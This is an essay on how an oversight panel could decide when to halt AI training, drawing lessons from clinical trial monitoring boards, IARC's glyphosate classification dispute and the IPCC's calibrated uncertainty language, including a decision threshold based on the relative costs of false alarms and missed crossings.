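Committees and sponsors normally keep their disagreements private, but one became public in March 2021. On 22 March, AstraZeneca announced that its COVID-19 vaccine had been 79% effective in a US trial. That night the monitoring board wrote to object that the company had used outdated figures that favoured the vaccine, according to The Nation Thailand's *AstraZeneca used 'outdated and potentially misleading' data*. The board put the effectiveness at 69–74%, according to ContagionLive's *NIAID, Review Board Challenges New AstraZeneca COVID-19 Vaccine Data* (2021). On 23 March the US National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases published a statement urging the company to release up-to-date figures, a step Time called unusual. AstraZeneca agreed the same day to work with the board, according to CIDRAP's *Officials reexamining AstraZeneca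 COVID vaccine data*.

The dispute was about publicity, not about whether to stop the trial. But the board could spot a selective account within hours because it had seen the full data, and a government institute was willing to make the board's complaint public. A halt panel would need a similar ally or the right to publish its own objections.

### What stopping early costs

Trials that stop early because a treatment seems to work tend to exaggerate its benefit. Results are most likely to cross a stopping boundary when chance has inflated them, and the trial then ends before later patients can bring the average down. *Stopping Randomized Trials Early for Benefit and Estimation of Treatment Effects* (Bassler, Briel and colleagues, 2010) compared 91 such trials with 424 that had asked the same questions and not stopped early. On average, the relative risk (the risk with the treatment divided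 by the risk without it) in the trials that stopped early was 0.71 times that in the others. If the other trials found a 20% reduction in risk, those that stopped early would typically report 43%.

The comparison probably overstates the problem because its benchmark excludes the early-stopped trials, which provide some of the most favourable evidence. When Bassler and colleagues included them, the ratio was 0.85. The exaggeration was greatest in trials with fewer than 500 deaths or other outcome events. A formal stopping rule made no clear difference to the exaggeration after the researchers adjusted for the number of events.

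An AI panel would face the same bias. If it halted training as soon as its estimate of the speed-up passed two, that estimate would, on average, be too high. Developers could reasonably ask for a second measurement, like the repeat analysis in the hormone trial. The panel should be ready to make one within days, because a halt might end the activity the panel needs to measure.

The hormone trial's sponsor announced the halt using a simpler analysis than the one that had led to it. In the published analysis, the increase in breast cancer was only borderline, and critics questioned whether the finding was real. A halt panel should publish the measure it used to make its decision.

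### What a panel on AI could borrow

The panel's charter would be a natural place to define the hypothetical trigger, a doubling of the pace of AI research. Members could also practice by voting on imaginary cases, as the hormone trial's board did. One case might be a 1.85-fold speed-up measured against a doubtful baseline. This would reveal their disagreements before a real vote could halt a developer's training.

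Scheduled looks are also worth copying, but a constant boundary would suit an AI panel better than the O'Brien–Fleming boundaries. Those can be so strict at the first look because they are based on the assumption that a treatment's effect stays roughly the same while evidence accumulates. The pace of AI research changes with each new model, and the panel's first look might come just after the most dangerous advance. S. J. Pocock proposed a constant boundary for trials in 1977 (a *z* of 2.41 at each of five looks), though he now recommends against using it in trials.

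False alarms would also add up faster for an AI panel than in a trial. Each look at a trial includes all the earlier patients, so the results of successive looks overlap heavily, but the panel could learn little about this month's models from records about last year's. If monthly looks were fully independent and each had a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one in a year would be 46%. To bring that down to 5%, the panel would have to allow only about a 0.4% chance of a false alarm at each look, and it would then miss more real crossings. The right balance depends on how much harm each kind of error would do.

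When a trial may finish before a committee can usefully meet, the FDA suggests building in pauses, for example before each dose increase. AI developers could similarly pause before any training run much larger than the last, or before using a new model for research, so that the panel could rule without interrupting work under way.

Confidential access would let an AI panel's members examine trade secrets without publishing them. But a monitoring committee can announce only that a trial should continue because the full results normally come out later. A developer's records might never become public, so an AI panel would have to explain more when it ruled that a trigger had not been met.

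### What AI training lacks

The heart-drug board could detect the harm only because it had a placebo group. Sudden deaths are common after a heart attack, and without a comparison the doctors would probably have blamed the disease. An AI developer has no control group, and comparing its current progress with its past progress is a poor substitute because its staff and chips change too. Developers could instead randomly select some tasks for researchers to do without AI. That would measure how much AI speeds up those tasks, though not necessarily the research as a whole.

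A trial also has an agreed endpoint, the outcome that decides whether the treatment works. When hormones affected several diseases, the board could still count cancers, strokes and deaths, and combine them in an index it had defined in advance. The pace of research has no agreed measure, so a panel may be tempted to use an easy substitute, such as the share of code AI writes. The heart drugs show the danger of relying on a substitute, because they were approved for suppressing irregular heartbeats and did suppress them, but patients taking them died at a higher rate.

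The sponsor's willingness to cooperate is the hardest part of this model to reproduce for AI. US rules require a monitoring committee only for certain emergency research without patients' consent, yet many companies appoint one, agree to its charter and hand over their data because they need a result that regulators and doctors will trust. When a trial is halted for harm or failure, the company may also no longer want to sell the product. By contrast, an AI developer would have to stop because its product was working unusually well, and its competitors might not have accepted the same charter.

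## What happened when cancer experts had to give a one-word verdict?

The International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), the WHO's cancer research body in Lyon, asks groups of outside scientists whether something can cause cancer, and they answer with a category such as "probably carcinogenic". Unlike a trial's monitoring committee, which advises a sponsor that usually wants its help, IARC gives its verdicts whether or not manufacturers want them. In March 2015 one of its groups placed the weedkiller glyphosate in the "probably" category. Cancer patients then sued the manufacturer, members of the US Congress threatened IARC's funding, and the dispute was still going on in 2026.

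### How a working group reaches a category

IARC has evaluated more than 1,000 agents since the early 1970s, including chemicals, viruses, radiation and occupations such as house painting. About every five years, an advisory group recommends what to review next, and IARC chooses from that list. IARC can also add an agent if a new hazard needs urgent review.

Under the IARC (2019) rulebook, the Preamble, staff select each working group's members for their expertise and lack of conflicting interests. Most members have published research on the agents under review, so someone unconnected with a study has to lead the discussion of it. An expert with a conflict of interest whose knowledge the group needs can attend as an "invited specialist", who may speak but has no part in the verdict. Companies and health agencies can send observers.

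Preparation takes about a year. IARC announces the agents and calls for experts and data, and the members draft summaries of the studies. Two months before the meeting, IARC publishes the participants' names and declared interests so outsiders can report anything missing. The group then meets for about eight days. Specialist subgroups revise the drafts, and the full group agrees on the categories by consensus, meaning broad agreement but not necessarily unanimity. IARC publishes a summary within two to four weeks and the full volume about nine months after the meeting.

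The members consider three kinds of evidence: studies of cancer in people, experiments on animals, and research on mechanisms, such as whether the agent damages DNA. They grade each kind using defined terms. Human evidence is "sufficient" if the studies show a link and the members can rule out chance, bias and other causes with reasonable confidence. It is "limited" if a causal link is credible but they can't rule out chance, bias or other causes with that confidence. Animal evidence is normally sufficient if the agent causes extra tumours in two species, or in two independent studies of one species.

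Fixed rules then turn the grades into a category. These are the main combinations, leaving out some exceptions:

| Human evidence | Animal evidence | Evidence on mechanisms | Category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficient | Any | Any | Group 1, carcinogenic |
| Limited | Sufficient | Any | Group 2A, probably carcinogenic |
| Limited | Less than sufficient | Strong | Group 2A |
| Inadequate | Sufficient | Strong in human cells | Group 2A |
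| Limited | Less than sufficient | Not strong | Group 2B, possibly carcinogenic |
| Inadequate | Sufficient | Not strong in human cells | Group 2B |
| Inadequate | Less than sufficient | Strong | Group 2B |
| Inadequate | Less than sufficient | Not strong | Group 3, not classifiable |

Group 3 often means that scientists know too little about an agent, and it does not mean that the agent is safe. According to IARC (2018), its working groups had made 1,003 evaluations by January 2018. They put 120 agents in Group 1, 380 in the two parts of Group 2, and 502 in Group 3. They judged only one "probably not carcinogenic", a category that IARC has since dropped.

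### Hazard and risk

A hazard is something that can cause harm, while risk is how likely and how large that harm is at the exposure people actually have. IARC classifies only hazard, so its categories reflect how strong the evidence is that an agent can cause cancer, not how dangerous the agent is. Plutonium and processed meat are both in Group 1 because the evidence for each is sufficient, although processed meat is less dangerous.

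Timothy Pastoor, a toxicologist who had led safety research for most of his career, told a congressional hearing in 2018 that such a list "defies common sense". He noted that IARC had also listed caffeic acid, which occurs in apples and coffee. People who hear that something may cause cancer want to know how likely they are to get it, and the category doesn't give that likelihood. IARC argues that someone has to identify a hazard before anyone can estimate the risk, and that many people's exposure is unknown. But its wording has not helped, because "probably" and "possibly" sound like probabilities even though they have "no quantitative significance" under the Preamble. Until 2019 the official title of the series also contained the word "risks".

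The distinction matters for AI because most proposed triggers describe capabilities, and a dangerous capability is a hazard. Testing a model with its safeguards switched off can show that it can break into computer networks. The risk depends on who can use the model, what safeguards it normally has and how well companies defend their networks. A developer told to stop because of a hazard will almost certainly reply that the risk is low.

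### Glyphosate and the four verdicts

Glyphosate, the active ingredient of Monsanto's weedkiller Roundup, is the most widely used herbicide in the world. According to IARC (2015), 17 experts from 11 countries met from 3 to 10 March 2015 to evaluate it and four other pesticides. They found limited evidence that glyphosate causes cancer in people, mainly non-Hodgkin lymphoma, a cancer of the immune system. They also found sufficient evidence that it causes cancer in animals and strong evidence that it damages DNA. The limited human evidence and sufficient animal evidence put glyphosate in Group 2A under the earlier edition of the Preamble they used, as they would under the current one.

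Three other bodies then gave more reassuring answers:

| Body | Date | Finding on glyphosate |
|---|---|---|
| IARC | March 2015 | Probably carcinogenic to humans |
| European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) | November 2015 | Unlikely to pose a carcinogenic hazard to humans |
| Joint pesticide meeting of the WHO and the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) | May 2016 | Unlikely to pose a carcinogenic risk to humans through the diet |
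| US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) | December 2017 (draft) | Not likely to be carcinogenic to humans |

The WHO denied that the joint meeting had contradicted IARC and called the two findings "different, yet complementary", as quoted in the Genetic Literacy Project's *Contradicting IARC, World Health Organization says glyphosate unlikely to cause cancer* (2016). Monsanto had listed that website among the "industry partners" it planned to engage. The WHO had a point, because a substance can be a hazard at high doses and pose little risk at low ones. The joint meeting was assessing residues in food, and it could not rule out that glyphosate causes cancer in mice at very high doses.

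That explanation does not work for EFSA, which also ruled on hazard. Nature's *Debate rages over herbicide's cancer risk* (2015) reported that EFSA found the evidence did not support classifying glyphosate as a carcinogen at all. The two expert bodies gave opposite answers to much the same question, eight months apart.

### The scientific case against IARC's verdict

The two bodies had different evidence. In *Glyphosate toxicity and carcinogenicity* (Tarazona, Court-Marques and colleagues, 2017), staff from EFSA and Germany's risk assessment institute wrote that EU assessors had read the full reports of studies that manufacturers must submit. These included five valid animal studies that the IARC group had not used. IARC considers only public evidence, so its group knew the older industry studies through summaries that regulators had published in 1993 and 2004. Another review, with data from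 14 industry studies, came out shortly before the meeting, but the group thought its tables had too little detail to check.

With more studies to compare, the EU assessors saw no consistent pattern. In one study, for instance, more male mice developed lymphomas as the dose rose, but this didn't happen in others that used similar doses. Anyone who looks at a dozen studies, both sexes and many types of tumour will find some apparent trends by chance, just as a monitoring committee that checks its data often enough will eventually get a false alarm.

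Some of the trends also appeared only in mice that ate more than 4,000 milligrams of glyphosate per kilogram of body weight a day, over four times the recommended maximum for such tests. Mice on these doses lost weight or had damaged organs, which can itself lead to tumours. IARC replied that cancers had occurred without signs of poisoning, and that some were of types that untreated mice rarely develop.

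One of these high-dose studies shows how fragile the evidence was. Researchers fed four groups of about 50 male mice different amounts of glyphosate for two years. They first reported kidney tumours in 0, 0, 1 and 3 mice, from the untreated group up to the highest dose. By an exact test, a trend at least this strong would occur 1.9% of the time if glyphosate had no effect. Pathologists then re-examined the tissue and counted one tumour in the untreated group as well, which changed the figures to 1, 0, 1 and 3. Whether the revised trend is statistically significant depends on the choice of test, because the exact test now gives 6.5%, above the usual limit of 5%, while a common approximate test gives 3.4%.

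Robert Tarone, a retired statistician from the US National Cancer Institute, made the most telling criticism because he accepted IARC's rules, its focus on hazard and its selection of studies. He told the same congressional hearing, published as the House Science Committee's *In Defense of Scientific Integrity* (2018), that the group had left out results favourable to glyphosate from those same studies. He thought even a rating of "limited" would have been hard to justify for the animal evidence.

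Tarazona and colleagues also questioned the evidence that glyphosate damages DNA. They said tests in mammals had found damage mainly after researchers injected very high doses into the animals' abdomens, and that the damage might have been a side effect of dying cells. They also objected that IARC had combined results for glyphosate with results for commercial weedkillers, which contain other ingredients. IARC answered that its group had examined pure glyphosate separately and found strong evidence that it, too, damages DNA.

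Some studies that compared cancer patients with healthy people linked glyphosate to lymphoma. The Agricultural Health Study, which followed more than 50,000 American farmers and pesticide applicators, found no link. Most of the EU's experts gave the large study more weight. IARC's group thought the large study had not followed people for long enough, and found a statistically significant link when it combined all the studies.

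Under IARC's current rules, these judgements could put glyphosate in any of three categories. If Tarone is right about the animal evidence, it stays in Group 2A as long as the evidence on DNA is strong. If the EU assessors are also right about the DNA, it drops to Group 2B. If the human evidence is inadequate as well, it drops to Group 3.

The critics seem to have the stronger argument on the animal evidence, and the human evidence could be read either way. But the EU authors were defending their own assessment, and outsiders could not fully check all the industry reports it relied on. IARC also does not always take the more alarming view. Of the 53 pesticides both systems had assessed, about half received equivalent ratings, and the EU was stricter on 14 and more lenient on 11. However, IARC assessed eight of those 11 in recent volumes.

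### Monsanto's preparations

Monsanto had a lot to lose. The division that sold Roundup made about $1.9 billion in gross profit in 2015, according to a Canadian investigation summarised by the Society of Environmental Journalists. The company also knew when the verdict was coming, because IARC announces its meetings in advance.

Monsanto's *Preparedness and Engagement Plan for IARC Carcinogen Rating of Glyphosate* (2015), which court cases later made public, was last updated two weeks before the experts met. It includes the step "Orchestrate Outcry with IARC Decision", dated 10 March, the last day of the meeting. Industry groups were to lead the public response. Monsanto also planned three new scientific papers on glyphosate and aimed to "provide cover for regulatory agencies" that wanted to keep approving it. The company expected a 2B rating and thought 2A less likely. It had prepared its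 objections before it knew the verdict or the reasons for it.

Some of the science was less independent than it looked. *Spinning Science & Silencing Scientists* (2018), a report by House Science Committee Democrats, quotes a Monsanto scientist who wrote that he "ghost wrote" the review of 14 animal studies that IARC's group had found too brief. He was a named author of the review, so this was not ghostwriting in the usual sense, but the report also quotes emails about having outside experts "just edit & sign their names" to text that Monsanto had written. The report is partisan, and a Republican disputed one of its statements at the hearing, but the quotations come from Monsanto's own records.

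Monsanto's lawyers then sent the working group's US members and their employers wide-reaching subpoenas for drafts and emails, according to IARC's *Confidential briefing for Governing Council Members* (2016), written for the governments that oversee the agency. IARC tried to keep its drafts confidential, arguing that scientists must be able to change their minds without pressure from interested parties. Its opponents treated this as evidence of a cover-up. "If there is nothing to hide, why the secrecy?" asked Lamar Smith, the Republican who chaired the House science committee.

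### The charges in Congress and IARC's answers

In December 2017, Smith's committee warned that it might reconsider IARC's US funding unless the agency became more transparent. The United States had given the agency more than $48 million since 1985, according to the Genetic Literacy Project's *US House science committee warns IARC it 'may reconsider taxpayer funding'*. The hearing followed in February 2018. That June, House appropriators moved to withhold the US contribution of about $2 million a year, according to *House committee defoliates NIH funding for WHO program* (Williams).

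In the most damaging charge, Monsanto accused Aaron Blair, who had chaired the working group, of concealing evidence. Blair was also an investigator on the Agricultural Health Study and knew of newer, unpublished results that again showed no link between glyphosate and lymphoma. A Monsanto executive sent a Reuters reporter a six-page document making this accusation two months before Reuters published the story, according to the campaign group GMWatch's *"Monsanto Papers" show chummy undisclosed relationship between Kelland and Monsanto lobbyist*. Smith went further and said that IARC had not considered the study at all.

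Smith was wrong about that, because the group had reviewed the published results. In response to the narrower charge, IARC cited its rule against unpublished data and noted that the new analysis did not appear until 30 months after the meeting. Blair testified that nothing Monsanto's lawyers had shown him had changed his opinion. He followed the rules, but the rules have a weakness, because the group had to rule without newer results from the largest study even though its chair knew of them.

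Critics also accused IARC of changing a draft to make glyphosate look worse. IARC replied that most of the changes concerned a review co-written by a Monsanto scientist, and that the working group had judged that review impossible to check. The critics objected to the involvement of Christopher Portier, an invited specialist who worked part-time for an environmental organisation. IARC had published this tie two months before the meeting and kept him out of the verdict. Critics alleged that he had also been under contract to lawyers suing over glyphosate, but IARC knew of no such contract at the time. Monsanto's own observer said the meeting had followed the agency's procedures.

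The industry's complaint about the lack of outside review was fairer. The American Chemistry Council, a trade association, wanted IARC to open its findings to public comment and independent reviewers before publishing them. Working group members check one another's drafts, but no outsider checks the group's final reasoning before IARC announces the category.

### Lawsuits, a retraction and a break with Washington

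The German company Bayer inherited the lawsuits when it bought Monsanto in 2018. In 2020 it announced it would pay more than $10 billion to settle most of the claims that Roundup had caused cancer. IARC's finding gave patients an international expert body to cite, but it was not the only source of that liability, because juries also saw Monsanto's internal emails.

On 25 June 2026 the US Supreme Court sided with Monsanto in *Monsanto v. Durnell*, reversing a $1.25 million verdict (Targ, Leopold and colleagues, 2026). The justices held, seven to two, that states cannot make a manufacturer liable for leaving a cancer warning off a pesticide label if the EPA approved the label without one. Justice Kavanaugh wrote the opinion and Justice Jackson dissented (Hjelmaas, *SCOTUS Rules FIFRA Preempts State Failure-to-Warn Claims for Roundup Cancer Warnings*). The dispute was about who decides what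 the label must contain, not whether glyphosate causes cancer. In such cases the EPA's finding now prevails over IARC's.

In late 2025 a journal retracted a review from 2000 that had declared glyphosate safe and that regulators had cited for decades. The journal's editor concluded that Monsanto employees had secretly written the article and that it was "based solely on unpublished studies from Monsanto", according to *Landmark glyphosate safety study retracted for Monsanto ghostwriting, other ethics problems* by U.S. Right to Know, a campaign group. The EPA said it would not rely on the article in the updated assessment it planned to release for comment in 2026, The New Lede reported in *Citing "serious ethical concerns," journal retracts key Monsanto Roundup safety study* (2025). In July 2026 a large group of toxicologists called for the journal to reverse its decision, in *Retraction of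 the Landmark Glyphosate Safety Publication by Williams, Kroes and Munro* (Borgert, Abdollahi and colleagues, 2026). The retraction supports IARC's reluctance to trust summaries of data it can't see, but it does not show that glyphosate causes cancer, and the EU's case relied on the original animal studies.

Relations between the US government and IARC have worsened. The United States completed its withdrawal from the WHO on 22 January 2026, according to CDC's *United States Completes WHO Withdrawal* (2026). Genetic Literacy Project's *U.S. defunding International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC)* (2026) reported that by March the US National Institutes of Health was cutting its ties with IARC without a public announcement. IARC has its own member states, though, and the attendance list for its Governing Council's May meeting still included five American delegates. On 8 June the US health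 department accused IARC of advancing "politicized narratives" that people then cite in American legal disputes. The department's *Joint Statement on Preeminence of US Government Regulating Health Risks for Americans* argued that American institutions should make American regulatory decisions. The Supreme Court ruled for Monsanto on 25 June.

### Aspartame and two answers on one day

After the glyphosate dispute, IARC's member governments asked the agency to coordinate better with the WHO. On 14 July 2023 the two organisations jointly announced two findings on the sweetener aspartame. IARC had placed it in Group 2B, "possibly carcinogenic", because of limited evidence linking it to liver cancer. A joint WHO–FAO committee on food additives had kept the acceptable daily intake at up to 40 milligrams per kilogram of body weight. For a 70-kilogram adult, that is 2,800 milligrams, or 9 to 14 cans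 of diet drink containing 200 to 300 milligrams each.

The verdicts were compatible because IARC had assessed whether aspartame might cause cancer at all, while the other committee had assessed how much people could safely consume. Publishing them on the same day gave readers both the hazard and a practical limit. But Reuters had revealed the expected IARC category while the other committee was still meeting, so for two weeks many people knew only that a common sweetener was about to be called a possible carcinogen.

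A halt panel could likewise publish an estimate of risk alongside its ruling on whether a model has a capability. The agreement would have to state whether the ruling or the estimate triggers the halt. Otherwise a developer could accept that its model had the capability but keep training because the estimated risk was low.

### What to expect when money depends on one word

Glyphosate was one product, and IARC's verdict did not take it off the market. A halt ruling could stop a company's most important project, so developers would have even more reason than Monsanto to prepare. They might commission papers on how to measure the pace of research, line up friendly experts and draft their objections before the panel met. Since developers already produce much of the research on their own models, the panel should ask who wrote and paid for every study it uses.

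A developer that lost would also look for another expert body with a more favourable answer. Monsanto could cite three such bodies after the glyphosate verdict. Safety institutes in different countries could easily disagree about an AI model, especially if they ran different tests. An agreement should name the one body whose ruling counts and let the others submit evidence to it.

IARC's rules on how to combine the three streams of evidence were clear, but they left the group to decide which statistical test to trust and how to weigh conflicting studies. Much of the scientific dispute was about those choices. A halt panel's charter should therefore specify the statistical test as well as the trigger's terms, so that nobody can accuse the panel of picking the test to get the answer it wanted.

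The AI panel could not copy IARC's rule against unpublished evidence. Instead, members who know of relevant unpublished results should have to tell the panel, which could then demand the data. Blair's critics would have had much less to criticize if IARC had required members to disclose such results.

Members will also need protection. A panel should be able to keep its drafts private, as long as it publishes its reasons. It should have lawyers ready to resist demands for members' emails, and funding that no single government can withdraw after an unwelcome ruling. The $2 million a year that Congress threatened to withhold from IARC was tiny compared with the profits at stake, so threatening a panel's budget may be the cheapest way to pressure it.

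## How can a degree of confidence be turned into a yes or no?

The members of a halt panel will rarely be certain that AI has crossed a threshold. More often they will think it fairly probable, or improbable but possible, so they will need a cut-off that turns such a judgement into a ruling. IARC's categories don't provide one, because they grade the evidence without giving a probability. The IPCC has spent decades refining its calibrated language, a set of fixed terms for how sure its authors are, but it has no cut-off either because it never has to say yes or no.

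### The IPCC's two scales

IPCC authors follow the *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010), which defines separate scales for confidence and likelihood. They rate the evidence for a finding as limited, medium or robust and the agreement about it as low, medium or high, then choose one of five confidence levels, from "very low" to "very high". No formula connects the ratings to the level, so two teams could choose different levels for the same ratings. The guidance also warns authors not to treat confidence as a probability, so "high confidence" that AI has doubled the pace of research would not mean a 90% chance, or any other percentage.

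The likelihood scale does use percentages:

| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

The bands overlap, so a "likely" outcome may have a probability of 70% or 99%. Authors may not use "about as likely as not" to mean that they don't know. If a quantity is ambiguous or hard to measure, they should describe only the evidence and agreement, without assigning a level of confidence. The pace of AI research would probably be such a quantity until someone defined it.

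IPCC authors calculate some of their percentages with Bayesian statistics, which treat a probability as a degree of belief, and others with frequentist statistics, which concern how often a method would give a certain result over many repetitions. In *Interpreting the Probabilistic Language in IPCC Reports*, Dethier (2023) concluded that the IPCC's probability terms express only how compatible the evidence is with a hypothesis according to some method. A halt panel needs the probability that the trigger has been met, given the evidence, and should ask its statisticians for that specifically.

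### How people read the words

Readers often misunderstand the terms. In *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel*, Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009) asked 223 paid volunteers at the University of Illinois to read 13 sentences based on the IPCC's 2007 report and estimate the probability each was meant to convey. One group saw only the sentences. Another could open the IPCC's table of definitions at any time. The other two groups saw a range of percentages beside each term, either the IPCC's own or a narrower one.

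When the sentence gave no percentages, the median reading of "very unlikely" was 33%, the same as for "unlikely". When it included them, the median fell to 17%, still above the official limit of 10%. Giving readers the table helped little. The ranges they gave for a term fell entirely within the official band only 13.5% of the time with the table and 6.1% without it. Several sentences contained awkward double negatives, which may have confused readers, but the researchers found no systematic difference between sentences that used the same term.

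Budescu and other colleagues repeated the test in 24 countries with more than 10,000 people. Verma, Howgego and Padma reported for the news site SciDev.Net that 27% of readers understood the terms as the IPCC meant them, and 40% did when the percentages followed the words in brackets. According to Fordham University, Budescu's employer, most people took "very likely" to mean around 70%, though the IPCC uses it for at least 90%. Budescu suspected that some readers' own opinions of an event affected their estimates.

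The scientists who write the reports have trouble with the scale too. *Confidence levels and likelihood terms in IPCC reports* (Kause, Bruine de Bruin and colleagues, 2022) reports a survey that asked IPCC authors what probability range they would assign to various terms. For "very unlikely" with high confidence, 42% of the ranges fell within the official band. For "very unlikely" with medium confidence, only 20% did, although the level of confidence is not supposed to change the band. If a halt panel's members voted on whether a doubling was "very unlikely", they could agree on the words while disagreeing about the probability.

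The choice of words also affects how readers judge the science. Juanchich, Teigen and colleagues ran eight experiments with 4,150 people for *Negative verbal probabilities undermine communication of climate science*. In one of them, readers took both "unlikely" and "a small possibility" to mean roughly 20%. But 48% thought a scientist who called an outcome "unlikely" was disagreeing with other scientists, compared with 22% for "a small possibility". A panel that ordered a halt on an 8% probability would do better to call it "a small probability" than "very unlikely", and it should always publish the number.

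### How probable must it be?

Suppose the panel puts the probability that the trigger has been met at *p*. Let *F* be the cost of a false alarm and *M* the cost of a missed crossing. If the panel says yes, it is wrong with probability 1 − *p*, so the expected cost of error is (1 − *p*)*F*. If it says no, the expected cost is *pM*. Saying yes is at least as good when

(1 − *p*)*F* ≤ *pM*,

which rearranges to

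*p* ≥ *F* / (*F* + *M*).

This is a simple case of a general rule that the philosopher Richard Jeffrey described, which is to choose the action with the greater expected value. Jeffrey pointed out in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* (1956) that a choice between two actions requires only ratios of differences in value. Someone therefore has to say how many times worse one error is than the other, but doesn't have to put an absolute value on a catastrophe. *M* is how much worse it is to continue than to halt if the trigger has been met, so it already accounts for the losses from a justified halt.

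| A missed crossing compared with a false alarm | Probability needed for a "yes" |
|---|---|
| One third as bad | 75% |
| Equally bad | 50% |
| Twice as bad | 33% |
| 9 times as bad | 10% |
| 20 times as bad | 4.8% |
| 99 times as bad | 1% |

The invented trigger is met if AI has at least doubled the pace of research at some developer. Suppose the panel's best estimate is a speed-up of 1.6, and it is 90% sure that the true figure lies between 1.2 and 2.0, with the remaining 10% split equally between the two sides. The chance of a doubling is then 5%, which the IPCC would call "very unlikely". If a needless halt and a missed doubling are equally bad, training continues. If a missed doubling is 20 times worse, the panel should order a halt whenever the chance of a doubling is above 1/21, or about 4.8%. It should therefore order one here, even though it thinks AI has probably not doubled the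 pace. The term "very unlikely" is too broad to decide this, because it also covers a probability of 2%, which is below the threshold.

A low bar gives developers a reason to open their records. If better evidence narrowed the range to between 1.5 and 1.7, the chance of a doubling would almost disappear and training could go on. A high bar has the opposite effect. Suppose the best estimate is 2.2 but poor records leave a 90% range of 1.3 to 3.1. If the possible values follow a bell curve, the chance of a doubling is about 64%. Under a 75% bar, the developer would avoid a halt because of its poor records.

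The bar for halting also depends on how quickly the panel can correct its mistakes. Suppose it meets monthly, so a missed crossing goes uncorrected for 30 days, but it can repeat its measurement and lift a mistaken halt within 7 days. If a day of needless halt does as much harm as a day of training past the trigger, the bar is 7/(7 + 30), or 19%. If a day of training past the trigger does 20 times as much harm, the bar is about 1.2%. A charter that guaranteed a prompt repeat measurement would therefore justify halting on weaker evidence.

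The formula's weakness is that it requires a ratio on which informed people disagree. Some would say a missed crossing is twice as bad as a false alarm, which puts the bar at 33%, and others would say a thousand times as bad, which puts it at 0.1%. The experts would also struggle to give a meaningful number when the bar is very low, since few people can reliably tell a 3% chance from a 6% chance of something that has never happened.

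A low bar would also produce many false alarms. If the panel's probabilities were accurate, 19 out of 20 halts ordered at exactly 5% would be needless. Such a policy could be right and still not survive politically. NASA became more cautious after a single prediction, its 1992 ozone warning, did not come true. Governments that want early halts might do better to set a lower trigger, such as a speed-up of 1.5, and require the panel to think it more likely than not that the trigger has been met. In the example above, either rule would stop training, but the lower trigger would be much easier to defend in public. However, it would somewhat weaken developers' incentive to supply good records.

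### Inductive risk

Deciding how much confidence is enough for a yes is a moral judgement as well as a scientific one. The American philosopher Richard Rudner made the classic case for this in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953). He argued that evidence never completely proves a hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one must decide that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it has to be depends on how serious a mistake would be. People should demand more certainty that a drug contains no lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Philosophers call the danger of such mistakes inductive risk.

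One of Rudner's examples resembles a halt decision. Before the first atomic bomb test, the Manhattan Project scientists had to accept that the test would not start an uncontrollable chain reaction. Rudner wondered how probable they had required this to be, why they had not required a higher probability, and whether they had ever thought about the question in those terms.

One answer is that scientists should report the probability and leave the decision to others. Jeffrey defended a version of this using the example of a batch of polio vaccine that is probably free of live virus. A doctor who wants to inoculate children needs more certainty than a vet who wants to inoculate monkeys, so a scientist who declared the batch safe or unsafe would serve one of them badly. If the scientist reported the probability instead, the doctor and the vet could each decide whether it was high enough for their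 patients.

Jeffrey's argument works well for the IPCC, whose readers range from coastal planners to insurers and face thousands of different decisions. It is weaker for a halt trigger because the ruling serves one decision, whose consequences everyone knows beforehand. Jeffrey allowed that a scientist could judge whether a hypothesis was acceptable for one specific use. So he and Rudner could both accept a yes-or-no ruling on a halt, as long as someone had weighed the harm of a needless halt against the harm of a missed one.

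Rudner had also anticipated the proposal to report only probabilities. He argued that a scientist who states a probability of 5% has accepted the hypothesis that 5% is the right figure, and so must have decided that the evidence for it was good enough. Jeffrey replied that scientists need not "accept" that hypothesis either, but he counted the objection among the most serious to his view. The objection would matter in practice on a panel with a 4.8% threshold, where another week of checking might move the estimate from 5% to 4%.

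Values can also enter before anyone calculates a probability. Douglas (2000), in *Inductive risk and values in science*, argued that scientists also have to consider the consequences of error within the research itself, such as when they interpret their data. In her example, over more than a decade, three groups of experts examined the same slides of liver tissue from rats that had eaten dioxin, a toxic chemical. They counted different numbers of cancers because they used different standards for what a cancer looks like. A stricter standard produces fewer false positives but misses more real tumours.

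A halt panel would make many choices like this. Its members might have to decide whether an experiment counts as the AI's work if an AI agent designed it and a human corrected it. Counting it would raise the measured speed-up. Nobody could settle such cases by examining the data more closely, and a few hundred of them could move the estimate past the threshold.

Betz (2013), in *In defence of the value free ideal*, argued that scientists could avoid all these value judgements by making their uncertainty explicit and wording their findings carefully, and held up the IPCC as an example. If experts disagree about which experiments to count, they can report a range that covers both answers. This is good advice for an assessment, but if the honest range for the probability of a doubling is 2% to 15% and the bar is 4.8%, the range doesn't settle whether the bar has been met. A published response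 to Betz, *The example of the IPCC does not vindicate the Value Free Ideal*, argues that even the IPCC does not avoid value judgements. The IPCC's own guidance partly supports this criticism, because it tells authors that they can frame findings to minimise either false positives or false negatives, and that the choice affects which information they emphasise.

### Who sets the bar

Someone has to weigh missed crossings against false alarms, but it need not be the panel. Carrier (2021), in *What Does Good Science-Based Advice to Politics Look Like?*, regards such choices as society's to make and suggests that scientists identify the values they use as separate premises. For a halt trigger, the governments or companies that wrote it would state in the agreement, as a number, how much worse a missed crossing is than a false alarm. The panel would estimate the probability of a crossing, and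 its ruling would be calculated from the two numbers.

This division of labour would protect the members from the charge of halting an industry out of personal fear. Politicians would have to defend a figure such as 4.8% in public, which they may be reluctant to do. If the politicians left the bar out of the agreement, each member would apply their own, as the members of WHO's emergency committees seem to have done.

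The separation could never be complete. The panel would still have to classify doubtful experiments, so the charter should state which way to lean, or require the panel to publish its estimate under both readings. Members would also know the threshold, so one who thought a halt unwise could report 4% instead of 6%, and no one could prove the estimate was dishonest. This would be a little harder if members estimated the speed-up and its range and a statistician calculated the probability of a doubling, but a determined member could still do the calculation and adjust the estimates to fit.

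### Standards of proof

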